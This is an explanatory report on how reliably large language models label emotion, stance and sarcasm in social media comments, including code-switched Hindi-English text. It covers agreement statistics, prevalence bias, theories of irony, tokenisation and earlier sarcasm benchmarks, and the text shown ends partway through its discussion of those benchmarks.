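# How reliably language models label emotion and stance in sarcastic, ironic and code-switched comments

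## What is being labelled and how agreement is measured

Text annotation means labelling pieces of writing so that researchers can count and compare them. A political scientist studying public reaction to a new tax might collect fifty thousand comments on news videos, then label each comment for the feeling it expresses and the side its writer takes. Human coders long did this by hand, following written instructions. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used large language models (LLMs) such as GPT, Claude, Llama and Qwen, which learn from very large collections of text to predict how a passage continues.

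Social media comments are hard to label because people mock, use local expressions, and switch languages mid-sentence. A label based on the literal wording can then be wrong. If the errors all go in the same direction, they do not average out, even over fifty thousand comments, and they bias the totals. How much these errors matter depends on what the label was supposed to capture and whose judgement counts as correct.

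### Emotion, sentiment and stance

Sentiment is the positive, negative or neutral tone of a text, whatever the text is about. An emotion label is more specific and assigns the text a category such as anger, joy or sadness. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a writer who is furious about a delay, where the sentiment is negative and the emotion is anger. There is no agreed list of emotions. The psychologist Paul Ekman proposed six basic ones. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 27 plus "neutral", then grouped these into seven for a coarser analysis. Two studies of "emotion" may therefore give their coders seven categories or 28, and people agree less often when they have more categories to choose from.

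Stance is the position a writer expresses towards a given target, usually labelled favour, against or none. The target can be a person, a policy or a claim, and the comment need not mention it. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) discusses a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in the Republican field. If the target is Donald Trump, the stance is against, even though the tweet doesn't name him. Changing the target can also flip the label. For example, a tweet that favours legal abortion is against the pro-life movement.

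A comment's sentiment often differs from its stance. If the target is stricter air-pollution rules, the comment "The smog here is disgusting and the council does nothing" is negative in sentiment, but its writer almost certainly favours the rules. This combination is common, at least on controversial subjects. *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media* (2019) compared two tweet collections, in which more than half of the tweets supporting a target were negative in tone.

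The label "none" covers both comments that show the writer is neutral and comments that give no clue to the writer's stance. Mohammad and colleagues offered their coders both options, found that fewer than 1% of tweets were labelled neutral, and merged the two. Many codebooks also name a fallback label, such as "neutral", "other" or "no", for coders to use when unsure. This can affect results. In *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a collection of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, one coder labelled 144 posts "Other/Unclear", compared with 77 in the final reference labels. Using that coder's labels alone as the standard lowered the corrected estimate of the share of educational posts from 19.5% to 12.7%.

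### Irony, sarcasm and mixed language

Verbal irony is saying something while meaning something different, often the opposite. Sarcasm is verbal irony used to criticise or mock a person or thing. For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) collected tweets from the people who wrote them, and their examples show the difference. One tweet describes staring into the fridge without ever choosing anything as "a cool way to diet". This is irony but not sarcasm, because it mocks nobody in particular. Another thanks a writer for being so entertaining at a book signing. This is sarcasm because, as the tweeter explained, the writer had berated them there, but without that explanation the tweet would read as sincere thanks.

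Not all researchers distinguish sarcasm from irony. Oprea and Magdy also use "sarcasm" as an umbrella term for irony, satire, understatement, overstatement and rhetorical questions, and Song and colleagues treat irony detection as part of sarcasm detection because the two tasks overlap so much in practice. A result for "sarcasm" in one study may therefore cover comments that another study would leave out.

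Sarcasm also makes the other labels ambiguous before any model is involved. Mohammad and colleagues point out that people who mock something may be enjoying themselves, so their mood is positive while their attitude to the thing they mock is negative. The sentiment questionnaire for the tweets had a separate option for sarcasm, ridicule and mockery, which the researchers later merged with negative language. A team interested in the writer's mood could defensibly have merged it with positive language instead.

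Code-switching is the use of two or more languages in one comment or conversation. Some linguists reserve "code-mixing" for switches inside a sentence, but this report uses the two terms as synonyms, as do *A Two-Way Street* (Mazumder and Anil, 2026) and much of the literature. In the Hindi-English sentence "Is update ne mera phone slow kar diya" ("This update made my phone slow"), Hindi is the matrix language, the one that provides a mixed sentence's grammatical frame. The verb comes last, as is usual in Hindi, and the particle *ne* marks the update as what made the phone slow. English, which contributes *update*, *phone* and *slow*, is the embedded language.

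The same sentence is also an example of romanised text, which is typed in Latin letters although its language is normally written in another script. Hindi is normally written in Devanagari. Romanised text need not contain a second language. For example, *bahut accha* ("very good") is entirely Hindi. It also has no settled spelling, so *bahut* may also appear as *bohot* or *bhot*. Sheth, Sinha and colleagues (2025) say in *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* that language switching interacts with script changes and spelling variation, among other things, and that existing models and test sets represent these poorly.

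A short comment can be both sarcastic and code-switched. "Wah, great update, phone hi band ho gaya" means "Wow, great update, the phone itself has shut down". The sentiment is negative, the stance towards the update is against, and the emotion is probably anger, but the only openly evaluative words, *wah* and *great*, are positive.

### What an LLM annotator receives and returns

An LLM annotator is a large language model prompted to label texts in place of a human coder. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which a system prompt explains the task, defines the labels and sets the answer format, and a user prompt contains the comment. For a stance task, the system prompt might name the target, define "favour", "against" and "none", and ask for only one of those words.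 The researcher sends the same instructions with every comment, normally through a short program rather than a chat window, and stores each answer beside its comment.

The model converts the instructions and the comment into a long list of numbers, from which it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If "against" gets a probability of 0.7 and "favour" 0.2, a model set to choose the most likely continuation will write "against". Fang and colleagues compare this to logistic regression on a very large scale, and point out that the most likely continuation may not be the correct label. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time.

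A model asked for a numeric label may reply "two" or put the number in a sentence, so researchers either extract the label before counting or force a fixed output format. Some models also refuse to label certain comments. Dropping those comments changes the result if they differ from the rest, for instance by being more abusive.

Researchers use language models for labelling mostly to save time and money. Writing a prompt takes far less preparation than training a special-purpose classifier, and one model can code tens of thousands of comments in several languages without a team of coders for each, although Fang and colleagues note that hand-coding can still be cheaper for a small project. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 in which researchers prompted a model to measure a social concept, in a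 total of 50 tasks. In 47 of these tasks the model coded data, and the labels were usually used in the paper's main analysis. In 29 of the 50, the researchers gave the model only a word or short phrase for the concept, with no definition. A prompt that asks only "Is this comment sarcastic?" also lacks a definition, so it leaves the choice between the narrow and the broad sense of sarcasm to the model, and nobody can look up which one it applied.

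### Where the reference label comes from

Researchers score a model by comparing its labels with reference labels, the labels they treat as correct. Papers often call these "gold labels" or "ground truth", but both terms imply more certainty than is justified, because reference labels come from quite different sources.

Trained coders work from a codebook, practise on examples and talk through their disagreements. Their agreement shows that careful readers applying the same definitions reach the same reading, but not that this reading is what the writer meant. Coders from outside the writer's community may agree while all missing the meaning of a local expression. Sample size also matters. Desai and colleagues mention a comparison based on 50 posts out of 68,000. If 2% of the posts were sarcastic, a sample of that size would contain one sarcastic post on average.

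A crowd-majority label combines quick judgements from people hired online. Mohammad and colleagues collected at least eight stance judgements per tweet and kept a label only where at least 60% of the coders agreed, which excluded 28% of the tweets. The remaining labels show how most ordinary readers interpret a tweet. But the rule also removes comments on which readers disagree, probably including much subtle sarcasm, so a model's score on the remaining comments is weak evidence of how it would do on the excluded ones. The labels also depend on who the coders are. Oprea and Magdy cite earlier work in which Indian and American coders disagreed about sarcasm more across the two countries than within them.

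Only a comment's author can confirm what they intended. Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for three of their own non-sarcastic tweets and one sarcastic tweet, along with an explanation and a plain rewording of the sarcastic one. Li and colleagues had 123 people label the emotions in their own posts. Such labels depend on the author's memory and candour, but the larger difficulty is that other people may not be able to recover the intention from the text. A model may therefore mislabel a comment because the text never contained the necessary information. Using hashtags such as #sarcasm as labels is easier than asking authors but less reliable, because the tag may be the topic of the tweet ("#sarcasm annoys me!") and every untagged tweet counts as sincere by default.

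Some researchers get reference labels from other models, either by taking the majority answer of a panel or by having one strong model draft labels that people then verify. Fang and colleagues accept the second procedure as a way to save time. Without a human check, a panel's answer shows only that the models agree. Models trained on overlapping text can share a weakness, and if five models all label the phone-update comment positive, the reference label is unanimous but wrong. Desai and colleagues argue more generally that agreement with computed labels is little evidence of anything unless someone has validated those labels for the task. Most of the papers they found that used an off-the-shelf tool to produce reference labels had not validated them.

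Whether labels should come from commenters or readers depends on the research question. A study of how angry people were needs labels from the commenters themselves, while a study of how a thread came across needs labels from readers. Oprea and Magdy similarly say that intention matters for opinion research and the audience's interpretation matters for detecting hate speech.

### Reliability and validity

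Reliability is the consistency of labels across coders, runs or prompts, while validity is whether the labels capture what the researcher set out to measure. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity, since two witnesses to an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

An LLM annotator's reliability can far exceed its validity. At temperature zero, a model may label the phone-update comment positive on practically every run, which is close to perfect reliability but no validity. A harder test of reliability is to reword the instructions while keeping the task the same. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) calls consistency across such rewordings "inter-prompt reliability". A label that changes when "classify" is replaced with "decide" depends on something other than the comment,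 but a label that stays the same is not necessarily correct.

To check validity, most researchers compare the model's labels with a reference. Desai and colleagues found this check in 22 of their 27 papers, and most of the validated tasks had only one kind of validation. The comparison can be no better than the reference. Desai and colleagues also describe checking whether the model is measuring a related concept instead of the intended one. For stance, a researcher could run the model on comments like the one about smog to see whether it answers "against" whenever the wording is negative, which would mean it is measuring sentiment.

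### Misses, false alarms and prevalence

A model can make two kinds of error on a class such as "sarcastic". The miss rate is the share of true cases that the model fails to label, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-cases that it labels as cases. Medical papers report the same information as sensitivity (one minus the miss rate) and specificity (one minus the false alarm rate). Prevalence is the share of comments in a collection that belong to the class, and it is often what researchers want to estimate.

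Write p for the true prevalence. The comments that a model flags are of two sorts: true cases it did not miss, which make up p(1 − miss rate) of the whole, and non-cases it flagged by mistake, which make up (1 − p)(false alarm rate). Adding them gives an identity that holds for any model and any class:

estimated prevalence = p(1 − miss rate) + (1 − p)(false alarm rate)

Suppose a model misses 10% of sarcastic comments and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If half the comments are sarcastic, the errors cancel and the model's estimate of the sarcastic share is exactly 50%, although one label in ten is wrong. If 10% are sarcastic, the same model's estimate is 18%, and if 2% are, it is 11.6%, nearly six times the true share. When a class is rare, even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms because it applies to so many non-cases. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026), which deals with using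 an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, shows the same pattern in simulations. False alarms dominate the error when the condition is rare, and misses dominate when it is common.

Labelling errors also distort comparisons between groups. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, applies the identity to two samples and subtracts. The observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate), so with both rates at 10%, a true gap of 20 percentage points shows up as 16. This is fairly benign because the gap shrinks but keeps its direction, but it holds only if the error rates are the same in both groups. Suppose 30% of comments are sarcastic both in English and in a mixed language, and a model with no false alarms misses 10% of the sarcasm in English and half of it in the mixed language. The estimates would be 27% and 15%,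 and a researcher would report a difference that does not exist.

### Agreement beyond chance

Studies often sum up a model's performance as the percentage of comments on which it agrees with the coders. This figure is misleading for rare classes. Suppose coders label 100 of 1,000 comments as sarcastic, and the model flags 20, of which 15 are right. The model agrees with the coders on 91% of the comments but misses 85 of the 100 sarcastic ones.

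| | Coders: sarcastic | Coders: not sarcastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: sarcastic | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Model: not sarcastic | 85 | 895 | 980 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The model and the coders agree on 15 + 895 = 910 comments, so raw agreement is 91%, but the model misses 85 of the 100 sarcastic comments. Its false alarm rate is only 5 out of 900. By the identity above, its labels imply that 2% of comments are sarcastic, compared with 10% by the coders' labels.

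Chance-corrected agreement is agreement beyond what the label frequencies alone would produce. Cohen's kappa, the best-known measure of it for two coders, starts by asking how often the two would agree if each kept its own frequencies but handed out labels at random. Both would say "sarcastic" for 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2% of comments and both would say "not sarcastic" for 0.90 × 0.98 = 88.2%, which makes chance agreement 88.4%. Kappa is then the share of the remaining room that the actual agreement fills:

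kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.910 − 0.884) / (1 − 0.884) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. A model that never flagged any of these comments would have a kappa of exactly 0, even though its raw agreement would be 90%, only one percentage point below this model's.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two coders and calculates chance agreement from their pooled label frequencies. Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels and, on ordered scales such as emotion intensity, counts a disagreement as smaller when the labels are closer together. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, prefer alpha and object that Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each coder's own label frequencies, so a systematic difference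 between two coders can raise the score. In the example, pooling the frequencies lowers the score only slightly, from 0.22 to about 0.20.

None of these coefficients shows whether a model labels too many comments as sarcastic or too few. Kappa would be the same 0.22 if the coders had marked 20 comments and the model 100. Suppose a second model catches 90 of the 100 sarcastic comments and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. Its raw agreement is 90%, slightly lower than the first model's, but its kappa is about 0.59. The second model is much better for finding sarcastic comments, but the two are equally inaccurate for estimating how common sarcasm is. The first model's labels give a rate of 2% and the second's give 18%, compared with 10% from the coders.

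## How sarcasm, local meaning and mixed language lead to a wrong label

The causes of wrong labels are easier to see in a single comment than in kappa or the miss rate, which only count the errors. Suppose a monsoon shower floods a street in an Indian city, and someone comments under a news channel's video of it, "Wah, kya development hai, road pe free swimming pool" ("Wow, what development, a free swimming pool on the road").

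Most people who have watched the video will take this comment as a complaint, although it contains no negative word and blames nobody by name. Philosophers and linguists have three main accounts of how readers work out what such a comment means, and each implies something different about what a reader has to know.

### Three accounts of verbal irony

The philosopher Paul Grice treated irony as an open breach of a rule of conversation. Listeners normally assume that a speaker is cooperating, which includes saying only what he believes to be true. Unlike a liar, who hopes nobody notices the breach, an ironist breaks this rule so blatantly that the listener is bound to notice, which Grice called flouting. In his example, a man whose close associate has just betrayed his secret to a business rival calls the associate "a fine friend". His listeners know that he doesn't believe this, and he knows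 that they know. Unless the remark is pointless, he must mean something else closely related to it, and the obvious candidate is the opposite.

On this account, a reader of the flood comment needs to know that the street is under water, that the writer knows it too, and that the writer expects readers to know it. A viewer can get all of this from the video, but an LLM annotator that receives only the text has to guess it. Grice also described remarks that need two stages of interpretation, first as metaphor and then as irony. In the flood comment, the reader first has to understand that the swimming pool is the floodwater, and then that the praise is a complaint.

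But irony often involves more than saying the opposite of what one means. In *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers*, Mazzarella and Pouscoulous (2023) imagine two people finishing a bad restaurant meal, one of whom calls the food succulent. If she only meant that the food was poor, she would be telling her companion something he already knew, and in a roundabout way. She could also ask, ironically, whether he remembered to pick up the restaurant's business card, but a question has no opposite for the listener to recover. Grice later added that irony has to reflect a hostile or derogatory judgement, or a feeling such as indignation or contempt.

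The linguist Deirdre Wilson and the anthropologist Dan Sperber put that attitude at the centre of their account, in which an ironist echoes someone else's thought, or one that people generally share, in order to mock or reject it. Sperber and Wilson (1998) use "echo" broadly in *Irony and relevance*. If a friend promises to be ready by five, the ironic reply "You're so punctual!" repeats none of the friend's words, but it echoes the general expectation that people be on time. In the flood comment, "development" echoes a stock promise of Indian politicians, and "free" may echo the giveaways that parties announce before elections. A reader who doesn't know about these promises can still detect insincerity, but will find it harder to say whom the writer is mocking.

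The echo theory also explains why ironic remarks are usually praise meant as criticism, and seldom the reverse. Everyone wants things to go well, so a writer can always echo that wish when things go badly. When things go well, a negative remark works as irony only if a particular person expected or wanted the bad outcome. In Sperber and Wilson's example, a tennis player reaches a semi-final, and "John was certainly knocked out early" works as irony only if someone present had predicted an early defeat.

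Unlike Grice's theory, this one predicts that people should recognise irony more readily when they have seen what it echoes. Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984) tested this with a reading task in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*. According to Mazzarella and Pouscoulous, when a speaker who had found her way said "We are definitely lost!", readers were more likely to find it ironic if the story had earlier included the line "We are getting lost!". A researcher who exports comments to a spreadsheet and sends them to a model one at a time for labelling usually removes the remark being echoed, even when it was in the post directly above.

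The psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig proposed instead that irony is pretence. According to *On the pretense theory of irony* (1984), the speaker pretends to be someone with poor judgement addressing an audience that is not in on the act, and expects the real audience to see through it. The flood commenter would be playing a gullible citizen who is delighted by the new pool. To understand the comment, a reader has to recognise this character and see that the writer is mocking people who would talk like that. The government's admirers are therefore a possible target of the comment, along with the government.

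Researchers still dispute which account is right. Wilson has argued in later work that echo, but not pretence, is essential to standard cases of irony, while Popa-Wyatt (2014) combines the two. The dispute matters less for labelling, because on all three accounts recognising irony requires information that is not in the comment, whether about the event, an earlier statement or the kind of person the writer is imitating.

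### From literal praise to stance and emotion

The flood comment takes about six steps to label, and each can fail separately.

| Step | Intended reading | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the sentence | *Kya ... hai* is an exclamation: "what development!" | The model takes *kya* as a question word: "is this development?" |
| Identify the scene | The pool is floodwater | The model takes the pool to be a new public facility |
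| Notice the insincerity | Nobody wants a pool on a road, so the praise is mock praise | The model goes by *wah* and *free* and labels the comment positive |
| Find the target | Whoever promised development and neglected the drains | The model picks the wrong authority, or finds none |
| Assign the stance | Against that authority | The model answers "favour", or "against" for development itself |
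| Assign the emotion | Anger, contempt or amusement | The model answers "joy", or picks one of the three without evidence |

If a model got each of the six steps right 90% of the time, and the steps were independent, it would get all six right for only 53% of such comments. In practice the steps are not independent, and a model can also produce the right label after getting a step wrong. For example, if nearly everyone commenting under the video is furious with the city, a model that always answers "against" will score very well there, even though it doesn't interpret any of the jokes.

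The target step is the easiest to overlook, because researchers usually choose the target before labelling starts. Yus (2016) repeats Wilson's point that irony has a definite victim only when the echoed thought comes from a specific person or type of person. If the comment echoes the mayor's speech last week, the victim is the mayor, but if it echoes only the general hope that streets will be passable, there may be no definite victim. If the prompt asks for the stance towards the state government but the city council runs the drains, a careful coder might answer "none". A model may instead answer "against", because the comment is hostile and the prompt names only one target.

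The writer also doesn't necessarily oppose what the comment literally praises. Sperber and Wilson discuss a mother who looks at her child's messy room and says that she loves children who keep their rooms clean. She means it, and the irony is in saying it as if the room were tidy. In the same way, the flood commenter probably wants development and is annoyed at not getting it. The right label is "against" if the target is "the city government", but it might well be "favour" if the target is "urban development".

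### Why the stance flips and the emotion stays open

Most irony uses praise to criticise, so a literal reading usually turns opposition into support. Each such error changes the gap between the two sides by two comments, because it takes one from one side and adds it to the other. Suppose that of 1,000 comments, 500 are against the government, 300 are in favour and 200 are neither. Suppose also that 200 of the 500 comments against it are sarcastic praise. A model that reads half of these literally, and makes no other mistake, will count 400 against and 400 in favour. Mislabelling 10% of the comments has then erased a lead of 20 percentage points.

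Once a reader has spotted the sarcasm and the target, the stance is usually clear, because favour has an obvious opposite. The emotion is less clear, because joy has no single opposite. Sarcastic delight at the "swimming pool" could express anger, contempt, resignation or disgust. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous quote Wilson, who writes that an ironist's attitude can range from amused tolerance through disappointment to outrage and scorn. Wilson adds that people generally associate irony with the milder or more controlled part of this range. A model that labels every sarcastic complaint "anger" therefore probably overstates how angry a thread was.

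Gibbs, Bryant and Colston suggest that irony may be the form of figurative language most likely to prompt humour. A commenter can enjoy a joke about a flood while being angry about the drains, so a codebook that allows only one emotion per comment forces a choice between amusement and anger. Ekman's original six emotions include anger and disgust but not contempt, so a coder using them may have no good label for the most likely feeling. Two sensible coders could agree on the stance but disagree on the emotion, and the comment alone may not show which of them is right.

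### Reading irony that is not there

A model can also mistake sincere praise for sarcasm. "Wah, kya road hai" ("Wow, what a road") under a video of a new motorway is probably sincere, although it has the same form as the mock praise. Song and colleagues give the example of "Yeah, right", which can express agreement or dismissal, and conclude that no keyword always signals sarcasm. A model that treats enthusiasm about a government as a sure sign of sarcasm will count sincere supporters as opponents. This biases the totals towards opposition, and in threads with many real supporters the error could outweigh the benefit of catching sarcasm. Prompts that tell a model to look for hidden meaning carry this risk.

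People also find irony where none was intended, partly because they rely on what they know about the speaker. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous review experiments in which participants found the same statement more sarcastic when it came from a comedian than from someone in an occupation they associated with metaphor, such as an English professor. Occupation mattered most when the context did not favour either reading. Relying on a stereotype is reasonable when it is accurate, but a model that relied on a username or a party slogan in the same way could label the writer's presumed group instead of the comment.

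A rule such as "if sarcastic, reverse the label" also fails. In one of Sperber and Wilson's examples, a husband falsifies his travel expenses to buy his wife a present, and she tells him he is naughty. She is echoing disapproval that others might feel but she does not. Reversing the label from criticism to affection works here, but reversal would give the wrong answer for the mother who really does love tidy children.

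Some comments are only slightly ironic. When Lewis Carroll's Alice tells Humpty Dumpty that he seems very clever at explaining words, Sperber and Wilson read her remark as a mixture of awe, bafflement and a touch of irony. They regard such borderline cases as normal, since attitudes come in many shades. Coders who must label each comment as sarcastic or not have to draw a line between the two, and a model that draws it elsewhere will appear to make errors on comments that have no clear answer.

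At the other extreme, some phrases have an ironic meaning that has become fixed. Hardly anyone says "fat chance" to mean that something is likely. Sperber and Wilson compare such phrases to dead metaphors, which people interpret by routine. A model can learn "fat chance" as vocabulary, so labeling it correctly is weak evidence that the model would understand the flood comment.

### Expressions that change meaning between communities

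Local expressions cause a similar problem even without irony. Song and colleagues cite "spill the tea", which means to gossip, as an idiom that can't be understood word by word. In mainland China, an invitation to "drink tea" is a familiar euphemism for police questioning. A commenter who writes that a friend "was asked to tea" after criticising a local official is reporting something alarming, but read literally, the comment describes a neutral or even pleasant social event.

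Proverbs often express a stance without mentioning the target. If a city official blames a flood on unusual rain, a Hindi speaker might reply "Naach na jaane, aangan tedha" ("Can't dance, so the courtyard is crooked"), roughly the equivalent of "A bad workman blames his tools." The reply criticizes the official but mentions only dancing and a courtyard. Well-known proverbs are probably easy for a large model, because its training data will have included explanations of them. Proverbs are harder to interpret when a commenter quotes only half of one, changes a word to fit the news, or uses one from a language with little written text online.

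The same slang word or emoji can mean different things to people who share a language. In Hindi, *bhakt* means a religious devotee, but in Indian political arguments it is often an insult for an uncritical supporter of the government. A skull emoji under a video may mean death to an older reader and helpless laughter to a younger one. Many young Chinese users treat the plain smiling face as cold or sarcastic, while others still use it as a friendly smile. Someone labelling these comments needs to know which group the writer belongs to, but often has only a few words to judge from.

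Such meanings also change quickly. A model cannot have learned a euphemism that appeared after its training data ended, so the researcher would need to explain it in the prompt or give the model a way to look it up.

### What a change of language conveys

Bilingual people often switch languages because a word is more familiar in one of them, but a switch can also carry meaning. The linguist John Gumperz, whose work from the early 1980s is still a standard starting point, listed several functions of switching in conversation, including quoting someone, addressing a particular listener, adding an interjection, repeating a point for emphasis, and marking whether the speaker is talking personally or at a distance. Quotation matters most for irony, because a switch can show that the speaker is using someone else's words.

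Emotion also affects which language people use. In Jean-Marc Dewaele's large questionnaire studies of multilingual people, respondents generally felt that swear words were more forceful in their first language. In 2016, Koustav Rudra and colleagues examined 430,000 tweets from Hindi-English bilinguals and found that the writers preferred Hindi for negative opinions and for swearing. This is only a tendency, so a model should not treat a switch into Hindi as proof of anger, but the switch can be useful evidence when the words are ambiguous.

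In the flood comment, "development" is a better candidate for a meaningful switch than "road" or "swimming pool", which probably aren't meaningful switches because both are ordinary words in urban Hindi. Hindi has a common word for development, *vikas*, and the English word may bring to mind planning documents and investment brochures. The commenter could be using it inside a Hindi exclamation to mock official language. Audiences call out *wah* to applaud a singer or a poet, so it also works well as mock applause.

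Translation removes much of the tone that comes from switching languages. "Wow, what development, a free swimming pool on the road" is a fair English version and is still funny, but "wow" lacks the link with applause that *wah* has, and "development" no longer stands out from the other words. Translating all comments into English before labelling may still improve the labels if the model is much better at English. The errors it causes are mainly on comments whose tone depends on the switch, so a good average score after translation can hide worse results on sarcasm.

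Models have trouble with text that mixes languages, even without irony. Sheth and colleagues report that multilingual models do worse on it than on text in a single language, mainly because their training data contains too little of it. They also describe models that fall back on shallow word cues when the evidence for a meaning is split between two languages. In the flood comment, those cues are *wah* and "free", and both suggest the wrong label.

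### How a model splits romanised words

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into pieces called tokens, using a fixed vocabulary. The most common way to build this vocabulary is to start with single characters or bytes and repeatedly join the pair that occurs together most often in a large sample of text. Frequent words end up as single tokens, and rare strings remain split into several. English dominates most of these samples, so "swimming" is likely to be one token.

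Writers spell romanised Hindi words in several ways. *Zabardast* ("terrific") also appears as *jabardast* and *zbrdst*. A tokeniser might split these into *zab-ard-ast*, *j-abard-ast* and *z-br-d-st*, although the exact pieces differ between models. The model then has to learn that three different sequences mean the same thing, with few examples of any rare spelling. A drawn-out *waaaaah* causes the same problem, and its extra letters may be the writer's main signal of sarcasm.

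The opposite problem occurs when a romanised word looks English. In romanised Hindi, *main* can mean "I", *to* can mean "then", and *are* can be an exclamation like "hey". The tokeniser may give each of these the same token as the English word, so the model has to infer the language from the neighbouring words. This is easy in a long Hindi sentence but can be difficult in a four-word comment that switches language halfway through.

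Models can still recognise a word that the tokeniser has split in an unusual way. They regularly recover misspelled English words from fragments, and large recent models have been trained on a great deal of romanised Hindi. It is also hard to tell how many errors come from the tokeniser, because the spellings it breaks up were rare in the text used to build it and are usually rare in the model's training data too. A better tokeniser would not fix errors caused by too little training data.

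### Two studies of shortcuts

Models may also have general tendencies that affect labels regardless of the language. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) examined how sharply models separate emotions from one another. The researchers adapted about five situations for each of 15 emotions from descriptions given by participants in an earlier psychology study. They expanded the set with GPT-4o, and people then checked and edited the results, leaving 270 short everyday scenarios, each presented with its emotion named. Then 72 adults in the United States and eight LLMs, including GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek R1, rated the situations on 17 scales, such as how pleasant they were and how much effort they took.

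The researchers next trained a simple classifier to guess the emotion from the ratings alone. It scored 0.26 with the human ratings and 0.63 to 0.80 with the models' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both misses and false alarms. People's ratings for the same emotion varied widely across situations and overlapped with their ratings for other emotions, whereas each model's ratings formed compact, well-separated groups. Different models also resembled one another more than different groups of people did. Newer models were no closer to people, since GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash were among those that separated the emotions most sharply. Asking the models to answer as people of various nationalities made almost no difference.

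Some of the overlap in the human data comes from differences between individuals, because fewer than four people on average rated each scenario. The researchers checked for this noise and still found the gap. When they repeated the test without telling the models the emotion, the models misidentified the intended emotion 47% of the time, but their ratings were still more sharply separated than those of people who had been told it.

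The study measured ratings of clear, invented situations, so it does not show how often models mislabel comments. It does suggest a risk for comments like the one about the flood, which may mix anger, contempt and amusement. A model with sharply separated categories may consistently assign only one of these emotions, and other models may assign the same one. The researchers note that this consistency can help make annotation reproducible. But it is another reason not to take agreement between models as a sign that a comment's emotion is clear.

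Models may take a shortcut and judge a writer's stance by their style. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) tested whether dialect and text complexity affect the stance labels of five models: GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and FLAN-T5-large. For dialect, they used tweets about Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, sorted by an automatic classifier into African American English and Standard American English. For tweets with the same true stance, they measured how often a model mislabelled those in each dialect and took the difference between the two rates, so 0 means equal treatment.

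The average gap, ignoring its direction, ranged from 0.04 for GPT-3.5 to 0.09 for Mistral. These gaps are small and probably partly due to chance. Only 339 of the 20,914 tweets counted as African American English. If they were spread evenly over three politicians and two stances, each comparison would use about 56 of them. For a model that is right 80% of the time, sampling error alone would produce an average gap of about 0.04, the same as GPT-3.5's. In the detailed results, only FLAN-T5 tends to associate African American English with opposition to Trump, and only weakly, although the paper's abstract highlights this association. Dubreuil and colleagues themselves say there is very little dialect bias.

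Text complexity had a larger effect in four of the five models. Dubreuil and colleagues measured it with a readability formula based on sentence and word length, which they applied to debate-site posts and another set of political tweets. The average gaps ranged from 0.07 for Llama to 0.20 for Falcon. The pattern was clearest for marijuana, where most of the models were less likely to recognise opposition when the post was simply written, with a gap of about 0.4 for Mistral. Complexity had almost no effect for abortion. For Barack Obama, Falcon linked simple writing to support, while Mistral, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3.5 linked complex writing to it.

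These gaps don't prove that the models' labels reflect a stereotype about people who write simply. Different people wrote the simple and complex posts and made different arguments, and the simple posts may have been harder to label for other reasons, such as leaving more unsaid. All five models are old, most are small, and some followed the instructions poorly. Llama gave something other than "favor" or "against" for 61% of the tweets in the dialect test. A stronger test would give current models the same argument in two dialects or at two levels of complexity, so that only the style differed.

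## Sarcasm tests with agreed answers

The most direct way to test whether a model recognises sarcasm is to give it posts for which researchers have already decided the correct labels, and count its errors. Some researchers have concluded from such tests that large language models are bad at sarcasm, and others that cheap models label it almost perfectly. The models improved between the tests, but the posts and labels also differed.

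Many of these tests use F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are sarcastic. Recall is the share of sarcastic posts that the model flags, or one minus the miss rate.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends on the share of posts that are sarcastic as well as on the model. A model that misses 10% of sarcastic posts and wrongly flags 20% of the others gets an F1 of 0.82 if 40% of the posts are sarcastic, but only 0.55 if 12.5% are. A low score on one collection and a high score on another may therefore reflect the same error rates.

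### Older tests on real posts

For the irony detection competition *SemEval-2018 Task 3*, Van Hee, Lefever and Hoste (2018) collected 3,000 English tweets tagged #irony, #sarcasm or #not. Three linguistics students each labelled a third of the tweets, and their Fleiss' kappa on a shared sample of 100 was 0.72. They judged about a fifth of the tagged tweets not ironic. The organisers added non-ironic tweets from the same users until the two classes were equal in size, and removed the hashtags before releasing the data to competitors. "Irony" here is broader than sarcasm, since it includes 401 tweets about ironic situations, such as internet trouble at a session on event technology.

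The organisers also dropped every test tweet that readers could recognise as ironic only with more context. This cut the test set from 958 tweets to 784 and removed about a third of the ironic tweets, lowering their share from half to 40%. Even on the clearer tweets that remained, the best of 43 teams had an official F1 of only 0.705.

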